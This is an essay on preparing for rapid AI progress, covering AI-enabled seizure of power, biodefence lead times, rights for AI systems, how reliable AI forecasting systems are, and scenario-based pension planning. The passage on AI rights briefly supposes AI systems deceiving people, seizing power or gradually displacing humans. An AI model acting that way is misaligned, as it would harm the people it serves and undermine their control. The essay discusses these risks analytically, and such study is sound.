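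Seventy or even thirty years of progress in a decade would still strain institutions, because people and procedures wouldn't speed up to match. At three times today's pace, a treaty that took six years to negotiate would take effect after eighteen years' worth of change. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold speed-up to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that the participants would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide in 24 hours.

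### When somebody else settles it first

A group that used AI to seize a country could lock in its own rule. Dictators today depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If machines that obeyed one person did those jobs, that check would disappear. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this might be possible with AI well short of superintelligence. When superintelligence arrived, citizens couldn't use it to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it.

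Legislators therefore need to decide who may command automated forces before those forces exist. Developers also need to decide what their systems should refuse to do. For example, if a company tells its system to obey both the US constitution and the president, someone has to decide how sure the system must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. That decision should be made before a crisis.

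Machine-learning researchers are among the people who could resist but will lose their influence early. AI companies depend on them, and they could refuse as a group to work for any company or government that crossed certain lines. MacAskill and Moorhouse want them to organise soon, because a threat to leave will carry little weight once AI does their work. If the researchers waited for better advice from AI, they would lose their leverage at about the time AI became good enough to advise them on using it.

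### Preparation that takes longer than the warning

Biological defence requires equipment that takes time to build. The Black Death killed between a third and half of Europe's people, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an engineered pathogen could spread faster, resist treatment and stay dormant for longer. They recommend systems to identify and track new pathogens, indoor lamps that disinfect the air with far-ultraviolet light, and stockpiles of protective equipment.

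Suppose a country wants 100 million reusable respirators to protect people from an engineered pathogen, and its factories can make 2 million a month. The order takes 50 months. If intelligence agencies can give six months' warning that somebody is close to building such a pathogen, and production starts only then, the country will have 12 million respirators when it needs them. To have all 100 million, it must start 44 months before the warning.

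AI might design a better respirator in an afternoon, but manufacturing it would take longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that building a high-tech factory takes one to three years, not counting permits, and their fastest example, Tesla's factory in Shanghai, took ten months. Procedures also cause delays. In 2020, a committee advising the US drug regulator met almost a month after Pfizer announced the results of its final vaccine trial, possibly because the regulator had to give at least 15 days' public notice of the meeting.

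MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to advance rapidly before industry grows rapidly. People could therefore gain the ability to design dangerous pathogens while factories are still slow to build, even if robots eventually build them much faster. Respirators and clean air would also help in a natural pandemic, so money spent on them wouldn't be wasted if AI progress stalled.

### Norms and bargains that set early

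Companies already influence whether people think AI systems have feelings, and they have commercial reasons to encourage either belief. Customers want companions that seem to have feelings, so companies have an incentive to build systems that act as if they do. But a system with rights would be less profitable, so companies also have an incentive to train systems to deny having feelings or to say they enjoy serving people. Either kind of training makes a system's statements about itself poor evidence of whether it has feelings, which will make it harder for later researchers to find out.

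MacAskill and Moorhouse compare owning AI systems to chicken farming, where breeders have produced birds that grow about four times as fast as in the 1950s. Billions of cheap meals now depend on those birds, which makes reform harder than it would have been at the start. An economy that depended on owning AI systems might be similarly hard to change, even if researchers later concluded that the systems could suffer.

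A reader of *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, a summary of the paper, thought the treatment of AI systems that could suffer might be the only challenge on the list, apart from AI safety, that couldn't wait. The reader thought the governance of space could wait, because if AI made progress ten times faster, ten years of work would take one year, and starting late would delay the result by only that year. But AI systems that could suffer might do so throughout the delay. Another reader replied that whoever built industry in space first could gain a lasting advantage, and that even very capable AI couldn't get the world's governments to agree instantly.

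The case for waiting for better models holds for research but not for treaties. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has lasted almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, and in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by around 2027. A rule requiring broad international consent for settlement probes beyond the Solar System, for example, is useful only if governments adopt it before the first launch.

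Some coalitions can form only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. The average share is the same, but the guarantee removes the risk of ending up with nothing. Once one country has won, it has no selfish reason to agree to share. Even if both countries agree early, one that later gained overwhelming power could break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that such promises would be very hard to make credible, and they hope AI could help to verify and enforce them.

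### What waiting is worth

Suppose an official has to choose between two policies. The right one is worth 100 and the wrong one is worth nothing. If the official decides now, the choice has a 60% chance of being right, so deciding now is worth 60. Waiting for better advice raises the chance to 90% but costs 10, so it is worth 90 − 10 = 80 if the decision is still open. If others have settled it by then, the result is worth only 20. With p as the chance that the decision stays open, waiting is worth

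80p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 60p

which is more than 60 only if p is above two-thirds.

A faster transition lowers p by giving others more opportunities to settle the question each year, but it may also raise p by bringing the advice sooner. If others settle such questions at a steady rate of r a year and the advice takes w years to arrive, p is e^(−rw). Waiting is then better when r × w is below about 0.41. The table covers several cases, with the loss from waiting kept at 10.

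| Transition | Rate at which others settle it, per year | Wait for advice | Chance it stays open | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 3 years | 74% | 64 |
| Everything three times faster | 0.3 | 1 year | 74% | 64 |
| Rivals three times faster, advice twice as fast | 0.3 | 1.5 years | 64% | 58 |
| Only rivals faster | 0.3 | 3 years | 41% | 44 |
| Only advice faster | 0.1 | 1 year | 90% | 74 |

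Speed alone is therefore no reason to decide early. If everything became three times faster, waiting would be worth as much as before. Waiting becomes the worse option when rivals speed up much more than advice does. Governments could create this gap by adopting AI slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse reported in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. Changing the procurement rules before a crisis would shorten the wait without anyone having to predict what the crisis will be.

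The result also depends on who would settle the question if the official waited. If the official expected others to produce a result worth 50 instead of 20, waiting would be better whenever p was above one-third. If the official expected their result to be worth nothing, p would have to be above three-quarters. An official who distrusts everyone else will therefore want to act sooner, and so will rivals who distrust the official.

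The official may be able to do better by accepting a small loss to keep the decision open. In the case where only rivals are faster, suppose a temporary agreement reduces the value of waiting by 5 but raises the chance that the decision stays open from 41% to 80%. Waiting would then be worth 20 + 60 × 0.8 − 5 = 63, slightly more than deciding now. The rule about settlement probes is such an agreement, since it would give people more time to decide how to settle space.

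### How much foresight is enough?

To judge whether to wait, the official must estimate roughly how soon the option will close and how bad that would be. Often this requires little knowledge of the world that follows. Someone who wants to prevent a permanent seizure of power needs to know only that a ruler with an automated army could stop everyone else from correcting mistakes, not what the economy of 2060 will produce. Respirators require even less foresight, because they work against many airborne pathogens that nobody has yet imagined.

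Planners can agree now to act when a particular event occurs, so they don't need to know when an intelligence explosion will start. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating the automation of half of machine-learning researchers' work as the sign that one has begun. They compare waiting for certainty to trying to buy home insurance after smoke has started coming under the kitchen door. Without an agreed trigger, a series of modest advances might never persuade enough people that something serious was happening.

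Keeping options open can itself cause lock-in. A temporary ban on using resources in space might last as long as the 1967 Outer Space Treaty has, and people would lose whatever those resources could have provided. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that restrictions could apply only after an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. The risk would fall further if the ban expired on a set date unless governments renewed it.

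Rights for AI systems are a much harder case, because we can know that norms will soon become fixed without knowing which norms we should want. Treating AI systems as property could cause harm on an enormous scale if they can suffer, but if they can't, rights would restrict people without benefiting the systems. The effects on human control are just as unclear. AI systems that could own property and make contracts might have less reason to deceive people or seize power, as Assadi also argues, but those rights could also help them gradually displace people. Whether this would be a disaster depends on what the systems want and what kind of civilisation they would build, so deciding on AI rights does require a view of the far future.

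In the waiting calculation, an official with no idea which policy is right has a 50% chance of choosing correctly. If a wrong choice did as much harm as a right choice did good, the expected benefit of deciding now would be zero, and waiting would be better no matter how likely others were to settle the question first. But waiting would keep the current policy, which lets companies own AI systems and treat them as they like, and that may be the harmful choice.

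A partial solution is to separate the rights that a later government could withdraw from those it couldn't. A ban on tormenting AI systems to blackmail people who care about them would have few downsides, and legislators could repeal it if researchers showed that the systems felt nothing. Voting rights could be harder to withdraw because, under a rule of one vote per copy, whichever system copied itself fastest would gain the most power and could then block repeal. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most important work now is research into which rights would be desirable, and they don't propose granting as many as possible.

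The pension ministry can use the same distinction. If it collects too much from today's thirty-year-olds, its successors can refund the money. If it collects too little and wages later collapse, they can't collect the difference from wages. The ministry doesn't need to forecast the world of 2061 to see that collecting too much would be easier to correct. But to decide how much extra to collect, it needs to estimate how likely wages are to collapse and weigh that against what the workers could do with the money now.

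## Can AI systems available before a singularity do the guiding?

The ministry could ask an AI forecasting system how likely wages are to collapse before 2061. FutureSearch, a company that sells such forecasts, takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars, while human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Most of these systems are large language models with added software that searches the news, splits a question into parts and combines several answers. In 2026 the best of them roughly caught up with very good human forecasters on standard tests, but those tests contain few questions like the ministry's.

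### How well AI systems forecast now

Metaculus regularly compares AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters it calls Pros. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and the Pros forecast 99 of them. The questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, all resolved between January and May. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the outcome that occurred to the Pros' probability for it.

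The ten best bots, pooled into a team, averaged −1.25. That corresponds to giving the true outcome about 1% less probability than the Pros did. The score in the previous comparison, from the second quarter of 2025, was −20, or about 18% less. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The 95% confidence interval for the spring score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result doesn't show which team was better. If the true gap is 1.25 points, establishing it would take about 830 shared questions, more than eight times as many as the tournament had.

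Wilson reports that by summer the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points, and four of the ten Pros outscored every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could pass its Pros by mid-2027. That projection was for single models with a standard set of instructions, so the specialised bots' early success doesn't refute it.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal forecasting cups for the first time. Hundreds of entrants took part, and AI systems also came second and fifth. The cup covered four months, and entrants earned the most points by staying closest to the true answer for longest, on questions such as the price of Brent crude oil. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and luck could have played a large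 part in the result of a single contest this short.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is larger, with 500 questions in each round. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half are generated from databases of things like share prices and economic statistics. As Epoch AI points out, no model can have seen the answers in training, because the events haven't happened yet. Scores are based on squared error, adjusted for each question's difficulty. They run from 0 to 100, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

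In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On market questions, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. By August it scored 76.6 on those questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters' median.

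That lead is less impressive than it looks. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate to compare superforecasters with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But the institute also admits that its comparison gets less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

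Another difficulty is that forecasters on the main leaderboard saw the market's price before answering a market question. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that repeating this price would have scored 70.9, and three-quarters of the entries did no better. Half of the market questions already had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so there was little left to forecast. The institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 when shown the price and 51.5 when not, which is barely better than always answering 50%. These were plain models with no access to news, and the best systems would surely beat 51.5 without a price, but there is no market on wages in 2061 for a system to consult.

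Most questions in all these tests resolve within weeks or months and have close precedents. Tesla has reported its deliveries every quarter for years, for example, so a forecaster can start from the last few figures. ForecastBench includes some longer questions, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* observed in April that the resolved ones lean towards the shortest horizons. The scores are therefore good evidence of how well AI systems can forecast next quarter's unemployment figure, but much weaker evidence of how well they can forecast a decade in which AI changes what employment means.

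### Why the scores might not carry over

A language model learns from text written before its training ended, and its forecasts get worse as that text gets older. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, cites a benchmark on which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years. Letting models look up recent articles reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. If the decline depends on how much the world has changed, the same loss would take about five months in a world changing ten times as fast.

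News can correct a system's facts, but not necessarily its assumptions about how the world behaves. The standard instructions for Metaculus's own bots tell them to put extra weight on the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for a question about Tesla's deliveries, but it would be bad advice during a singularity, when the status quo might last only weeks. A developer could easily delete the sentence, but a system tuned on past questions may still favor the status quo because doing so scored well on them.

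An example from Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* shows how such an assumption can affect a long-range forecast. Its author asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system answered 7%, citing the number of cold viruses and the difficulty of getting people to use preventive sprays. Its explanation added that halving colds "without transformative AI acceleration" was an extraordinarily high bar. If the 7% applies only to a world without such acceleration, it isn't an answer to the question. Suppose transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving early enough to matter and would raise the chance of success to 30%. The overall chance would then be

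0.6 × 7% + 0.4 × 30% = 16%

or more than twice the system's figure. The 40% and 30% are invented, but a forecast for 2040 needs some such figures, and the system's summary gave none.

Developers improve a forecasting system by grading its forecasts, which works well only if the outcomes are known quickly. Three-month questions provide four rounds of results a year, but a ten-year question asked in 2026 can't be graded until 2036, when the system will be long obsolete. The usual alternative is to test a model on past events and tell it to ignore what happened. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, models do this badly, and one study found a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to ignore the outcomes and models that had no information about them. Developers can instead train a model only on text from before a certain date, but even a flawless test of this kind would measure its forecasting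 only in periods without a singularity.

The ministry might hope to reduce these errors by averaging the answers of several systems, but the systems may share the same mistakes. If N equally accurate, unbiased forecasters have errors with a correlation of ρ, the average's error variance, as a fraction of one forecaster's, is

1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured this correlation on 568 questions for three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average was 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people. The table shows how much error variance would remain.

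| Forecasters averaged | Independent errors | Correlation 0.2, like people | Correlation 0.77, like the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 85% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 79% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 20% | 77% |

Three people would therefore reduce the error more than any number of equally correlated models. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes, as were models from the same developer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an extreme case in rough numerical estimates. On one set of questions, averaging didn't reduce the models' bias at all, though it would have cut it almost fourfold if their errors had been independent.

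Epidemic models also shared errors during the COVID-19 pandemic, a period of rapid change. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found that combining forecasts of cases improved accuracy by 34%, whereas unbiased models with independent errors would have improved it by 97%. Most of the forecasts came from conventional epidemic models, so shared errors aren't unique to language models. They come from developers using the same data and assumptions, as AI companies also tend to do.

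### Why they might carry over

Speed is the best reason to expect AI forecasters to remain useful. If the world changed ten times faster than it does today, a forecast that took people a week would be out of date by ten weeks' worth of change at today's pace, while one that took an AI ten minutes would still be current. At $5 each, the ministry could buy 2,000 AI forecasts for the price of one from superforecasters, enough to update 38 indicators every week for a year. Developers can also replace the underlying model every few months, so its training data needn't be four years old.

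AI systems can also read far more than people can. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the company Preseen says its agents interpreted election results in Amharic from Ethiopian documents for one Metaculus Cup question, and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. He says they do in half an hour what would take him a week. He once thought AI's weaker judgement would hold it back, but he now thinks people often use judgement because they lack time for a full analysis. He also reports that agents still sometimes misapply probability and fail to open some web pages. A ministry could use such agents to track what firms in fifty countries pay for accounting work and for the computing that might replace it.

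Speed also lets an AI system examine many more combinations of events. Ten yes-or-no uncertainties, such as whether computing stays scarce or a new tax passes, have 1,024 combinations. No panel of people would estimate the probability of every one, but Astral Codex Ten notes that an AI system could do so for somewhat more money. The ministry could then, in principle, see how its pension fund would fare in each. The estimates would be of little use if the model that produced them assumed slow change.

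These advantages suit decisions the ministry can revise. It doesn't need to know next year's wage-tax revenue accurately if it can get a good three-month forecast every morning and change the rate in time. If it can't undo a choice, forecasts that arrive afterward can't improve that choice.

### The case for building tools early

Several groups want people to build AI tools for strategy before they need them. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three. One would turn a vague question into precise ones and give probabilities for the answers, and would be as easy to use as a web search. Another would simulate hundreds of times how governments and companies might respond to a proposed policy, then report which early events mattered most. The third would analyse public records to suggest why an organisation did something and what it left out.

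Forethought argues that AI progress may become too fast for people to follow unaided, and that societies are approaching advanced AI with little idea of what the important choices are. If AI tools gave many people the same analysis, it would be harder for anyone to exploit private knowledge. The tools would also make it safer to leave hard questions for later.

Starting early also helps because a track record can't be built quickly. A tool that makes its first three-year forecast in 2027 will have its first result in 2030. If developers wait until 2030 because customers don't yet want the tool, the first result will come in 2033. Forethought accepts that some tools may have to be very good before there is much demand, and suggests building their components and track records in the meantime.

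### Skill, access, persuasion and trust

AI might become very good at engineering before it becomes good at philosophy or strategy. A developer can run a program to see if it works and check some mathematical proofs by computer, so models get clear feedback on both. There is no similar test for a plan to share power after an intelligence explosion. Forecasting falls in between, because only short-range questions have known answers so far.

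Few tests of AI have come close to measuring strategic judgement, and their results are mixed. A useful adviser must predict what would happen under each policy, not just what will happen. Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute think this ability will improve gradually, but that AI still trails the best superforecasters. They are also studying causal forecasts in Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe the difference it makes, which they can't do with real policies. However, Freeciv's rules stay fixed, while a singularity might change how the real world works.

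Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test of an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. The system did as well as the market but no better, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. The newspaper concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs". Matching the market is a respectable result, since many well-paid people try to beat it. But a system that follows prices will miss an abrupt technological change if traders miss it too.

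The best tools may also belong to a few companies or their richest customers. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky told Hürriyet Daily News (*Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers because they can act as soon as they expect a profit. He also worries that Russia or China might have better systems. Forethought warns that rich users could outmanoeuvre everyone else if forecasts keep improving as users spend more on computing.

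Liang's victory is evidence against this concern, since his cheap bot beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them. General models also trail specialised forecasters by only about six months, according to Astral Codex Ten. But Liang's bot and the general models depend on companies continuing to sell access to good models. And if change became ten times faster, a six-month delay would span as much change as five years do now.

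Even someone with the best tool may be unable to tell good advice from a plausible story. Forethought points out that nobody can check a simulated account of 2030 until 2030. In its scenario tool, an AI "game master" would decide how much each event mattered. A bias in those decisions would affect all of the hundreds of runs, so their agreement might look like strong evidence when it only reflected a shared mistake. An official who reads a fluent explanation of why wages will hold up may also forget that the same system could produce an equally fluent case for the opposite.

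Other decision-makers may ignore advice that is right. A survey reported in the World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) found that 60–69% of foresight practitioners used AI for early research, such as collecting and summarising signs of change. They thought AI used at that level was incapable of true judgement. Forethought adds that somebody inside an organisation has to stake their own reputation on a new tool, even if it would benefit the organisation. An official who follows an AI forecast that fails will have to explain why, and can't point to many others who made the same mistake, as they could with the usual growth model.

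Advertising the tools more widely would address one of these worries about trust but make the other worse. Publishing where a system does well and badly, as Forethought recommends, would help with both. People can also use AI without handing over the decision. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an older-generation AI assistant made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate.

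### What to check before relying on the advice

The ministry should first ask the seller for graded forecasts made as far ahead as the ministry needs, compared with a simple baseline and with any market price the system had seen. An excellent record on three-month forecasts doesn't show that the system can forecast 2061. The questions should also resemble the ministry's, since a system could forecast oil prices well and changes in tax law poorly.

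The ministry can check whether answers are consistent without waiting to see what happens. Suppose a system gives a 10% chance that wages fall below a third of national income by 2045. In separate sessions, it gives a 50% chance that AI can do nearly all work by 2040, and a 40% chance that wages fall that far by 2045 if AI can. The first answer should then be at least 50% × 40% = 20%. At least one of the three answers must be wrong, and the ministry shouldn't use any of them to set a contribution rate until it knows which.

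A harder test is to change an assumption and check whether the system works out the consequences. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that if a user asks a system to suppose that AI will advance quickly, it raises its estimates on every AI question without working out the implications. The ministry could ask a system to suppose that software can do an accountant's job in 2029, and then ask what would happen to accountancy firms' profits, their employees' mortgages, and the income tax that both groups pay. If the system changes its date for AGI but not its tax forecast, it hasn't used the assumption.

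Disagreement between systems shows where somebody should look more closely. Agreement is much less useful, especially between models from one developer, so the ministry should also ask a few people to forecast before they see the AI's answer. It should ask the system to argue for the opposite policy too. If officials find both arguments equally convincing, they should rely on the facts they can verify.

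Finally, the ministry can ask what it should expect to see within a year if the advice is right. A system that predicts a collapse in accountants' pay by 2032 might predict fewer trainee vacancies by next autumn. Officials should write the prediction down, with a probability, before they act on the advice. If vacancies rise instead, they will have a reason to question the 2032 forecast while they can still change the rate, though the forecast could still turn out to be right.

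## How should a conservative scenario be chosen?

The ministry has to set a contribution rate before it knows whether trainee vacancies will fall, and someone will probably suggest using a conservative scenario. Two officials could choose scenarios that are both fairly called conservative and still reach opposite conclusions. One might assume that AI stops improving, so wages keep paying for pensions as they do now. The other might assume that wages collapse in the 2030s, so the fund needs far more money.

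### Four meanings of the word

People who ask for a conservative scenario may want any of four things:

- **Closest to the present:** the future differs as little as possible from today.
- **Fewest new assumptions:** the scenario relies on as little as possible that nobody has yet observed.
- **Most cautious about harm:** if the scenario is wrong, the real outcome is likely to be better.
- **Weakest sufficient premise:** the scenario assumes only what the argument needs to reach its conclusion.

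A planner who wants to stay close to the present must choose whether to hold constant today's technology or today's rate of improvement. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026), describes a scenario of each kind. In "Progress Stalls", the best AI systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. In "Progress Continues", AI improves as much in the five years after 2025 as it did in the five years before. By the paper's estimate, the longest programming tasks that AI could complete more than half of the time in mid-2030 would take a human expert 4 hours if progress stalls and 24 days if it continues.

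Counting new assumptions doesn't settle whether a stall or continued progress is the more conservative scenario. A stall needs no new inventions, but something has to stop a trend that has lasted for years. For progress to continue, somebody has to keep finding money, chips and electricity for ever-larger systems. Precedent doesn't settle it either, since Hobbs and colleagues give one for each scenario. The speed of passenger aircraft rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, while computer chips kept doubling in power about every two years for five decades.

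Which scenario is conservative depends on the harm the planner wants to avoid. For a treasury that hopes AI will bring in extra revenue, slow progress is the cautious assumption, because the government then won't spend money that may never arrive. The same assumption is risky for officials who write safety rules, because it could leave them without safeguards when they need them. A pension ministry also forecasts revenue, but its revenue comes from wages, and fast progress might shrink the total wage bill even while making the country richer. Assuming slow progress could therefore be reckless for the pension ministry, even though it is cautious for the treasury.

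| Decision | Costlier mistake | Cautious assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending expected revenue from AI-driven growth | Committing money that never arrives | Slow progress |
| Writing safety rules for AI developers | Lacking safeguards when systems become dangerous | Fast progress |
| Funding pensions from a wage tax | Collecting too little before wages fall | Fast progress |
| Building a power station for data centres | Building capacity that nobody uses | Slow progress |

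Looking for the weakest sufficient premise tests an argument without favouring slow or fast progress. Britain's Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) warns that AI could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements, for example through cyberattacks or people's dependence on it. A proposal to secure hospital computers could rely on that premise alone, which someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away would have no reason to reject. The wage result in Hanson's *The Age of Em* is similarly robust because it requires cheap copying but not brain scans. A proposal to replace the wage tax within three years needs a much stronger premise.

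A scenario is therefore conservative only for a particular decision, and only once the planner has worked out which mistake would do more harm. A government that chooses scenarios this way could look inconsistent, because the treasury might assume slow AI progress while the ministry assumes fast progress in the same budget. It would be more honest for both to use the same probability of fast progress and make different choices because their mistakes would have different consequences.

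### How likely is likely enough?

Like the $1 precaution against a $100 loss, any preparation is worth buying if the loss is likely enough. If preparing costs C and would prevent a loss of L, the probability of the loss, p, must satisfy

p > C/L

If preparing for a wage collapse costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50, it is worthwhile when the probability of a collapse is at least 2%. Two officials who put that probability at 5% and 60% should therefore both vote to prepare. The weakest premise that supports their decision is that the probability is at least 2%, so this is the only claim about the future they need to defend.

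The threshold rises if the preparation might fail or only partly work. If it would prevent only half of the loss, its benefit falls from 50 to 25 and the threshold becomes 4%. If there is also only a 50% chance of finishing in time, the threshold is 8%. An official who ignores these reductions in the expected benefit will prepare for too many things.

The rule is least useful for enormous losses. If L were a million times C, following the rule would mean preparing for anything more likely than one in a million, and nobody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented event is one in a million or one in a hundred million. Anyone could then justify almost any precaution by describing a bad enough disaster. The rule works best when the threshold is well outside the range of informed estimates. If those estimates range from 1% to 5% and the threshold is 2%, the ministry needs better evidence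 or a cheaper precaution.

### Three plans and two worlds

The ministry usually has more than two options. It could keep its present rate and do nothing else, which would work well if AI progress is slow. It could rebuild the system around a fund of shares and a tax on capital, which would be expensive but would protect pensions if progress is fast. Or it could raise contributions slightly and draft the new tax without introducing it. The table gives invented costs for each plan, in billions. Regret is a plan's cost in a given world minus the cost of the best plan for that world.

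| Plan | Cost in slow world | Cost in fast world | Regret in slow world | Regret in fast world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-only | 0 | 50 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Fast-only | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed | 4 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

The mixed plan isn't the best plan for either world, but its largest regret is the smallest. Officials who can't agree on any probabilities might choose it for that reason. If they can agree on the probability of a fast world, q, they can compare the average costs:

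- Slow-only: 50q
- Mixed: 4(1 − q) + 12q = 4 + 8q
- Fast-only: 10(1 − q) + 5q = 10 − 5q

The mixed plan is cheapest when q is between 4/42 (about 10%), where it costs the same as the slow-only plan, and 6/13 (about 46%), where it costs the same as the fast-only plan. A ministry whose advisers put the chance of a fast world at 15%, 25% and 40% can therefore adopt the mixed plan without deciding which estimate is right.

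Minimising the largest regret and minimising the largest cost both sound like natural rules for a cautious person. The second rule favours the fast-only plan, which never costs more than 10, whereas the mixed plan can cost 12. So even officials who agree on every number in the table and want to be cautious can disagree about which plan to choose.

A plan's regret also depends on which other plans are on the list. Suppose a consultant proposes an extreme plan that costs 30 in the slow world and nothing in the fast one. Only someone more than 80% sure of a fast world would choose it. But it lowers the best cost in the fast world from 5 to 0, which raises the mixed plan's largest regret to 12, while the fast-only plan's stays at 10. A ministry that minimises regret would now switch from the mixed plan to the fast-only plan because of a proposal it does not intend to adopt. Comparing plans by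 average cost avoids this problem. Regret is still useful for finding a compromise between people who disagree about probabilities, but officials should check whether removing the most extreme plan would change their choice.

### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Real planners must consider many more than two worlds. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method for such cases partly because of an argument in the 1980s about its computer simulations of combat. In April 1982, Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands and a British task force set sail to retake them. Sceptics at RAND challenged the simulations' supporters to predict the war, since both sides' forces were known and the ships would take two months to arrive. The supporters declined, saying the models were for insight rather than prediction, and the sceptics questioned the value of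 that insight.

RAND researchers later developed a method called *robust decision making*. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as using computation to reach better decisions instead of better predictions. Analysts start with a plan, whereas they would usually try to agree on what will happen and then pick the best plan for it. They run a model of the plan under thousands of different assumptions and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the plan and repeat the process, looking for a plan that does reasonably well across most of the futures, even if it isn't the best for any of them.

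Suppose the ministry simulates its present plan in 1,000 futures, varying the year in which AI can do most office work, labour's share of income afterwards, the return on the pension fund, and how long parliament takes to pass a new tax. The fund runs out of money in 240 of them. Using a statistical search, analysts find that in 200 of these failures, labour's share falls below half before 2040 and parliament takes more than four years to respond. These two conditions therefore cover 83% of the failures. They occur together in only 260 of the 1,000 futures, and the fund runs out in 77% of those. Officials learn that they should worry less about when AI arrives and more about parliament's delay. They could ask parliament to pass a tax now that takes effect automatically if labour's share falls, then run the 1,000 futures again.

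The plan fails in 24% of the simulated futures, but that figure depends on the range the analysts chose for each input, so it isn't the plan's probability of failing. Including more late dates for AI would have lowered it without any change in the world. More importantly, the simulation varies only numbers. All 1,000 futures have a parliament, a currency and a fund that owns its shares, so the results can't show what would happen to the plan without these institutions or the courts it depends on.

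Another RAND technique, *assumption-based planning*, helps with this. Planners search the written plan for "load-bearing" assumptions, whose failure would ruin it, and ask which of them could fail during the plan's lifetime. For each of these, they look for a way to make failure less likely, a way to cope if it fails anyway, and a warning sign. If the ministry depends on courts to protect shareholders in 2061, it could support laws that make expropriation harder, invest in public housing so that pensioners would need less income, and watch for governments that start to seize shares in AI companies. The technique works only if somebody notices the assumption, so officials should give the plan to people who don't share their profession or politics.

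Planners mostly use robust decision making for slower problems than AI. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water resources, energy and coastal resilience, where people often don't know or can't agree how actions lead to consequences. But the physics of rivers won't change, and a water company can usually revise its plan several times before a new reservoir fills. The ministry can be much less sure that the equations in its model will stay valid, and it may get fewer chances to revise its plan.

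### Indicators that change the plan

A mixed plan makes most sense as a temporary measure until better evidence arrives. Officials should decide in advance what evidence would make them abandon it, because they will be tempted to explain away bad news later. A useful indicator needs a threshold, a date, someone to measure it, and an action that follows. For example, the ministry might decide that if average pay for routine accounting work falls by 20% before the end of 2027, it will introduce the new tax in the following budget.

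Whether an indicator is worth watching depends on how much more often it appears in one world than in the other. Suppose the ministry puts the chance of a fast world at 20%, and expects the fall in pay to appear in 80% of fast worlds and 10% of slow ones. If pay falls, the probability of a fast world becomes

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67%

If pay doesn't fall by the date, the same calculation gives 5%. Given the costs in the table of plans, the ministry would choose a different plan for each result.

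| Evidence | Chance of a fast world | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | Mixed |
| Pay falls by the date | 67% | Fast-only |
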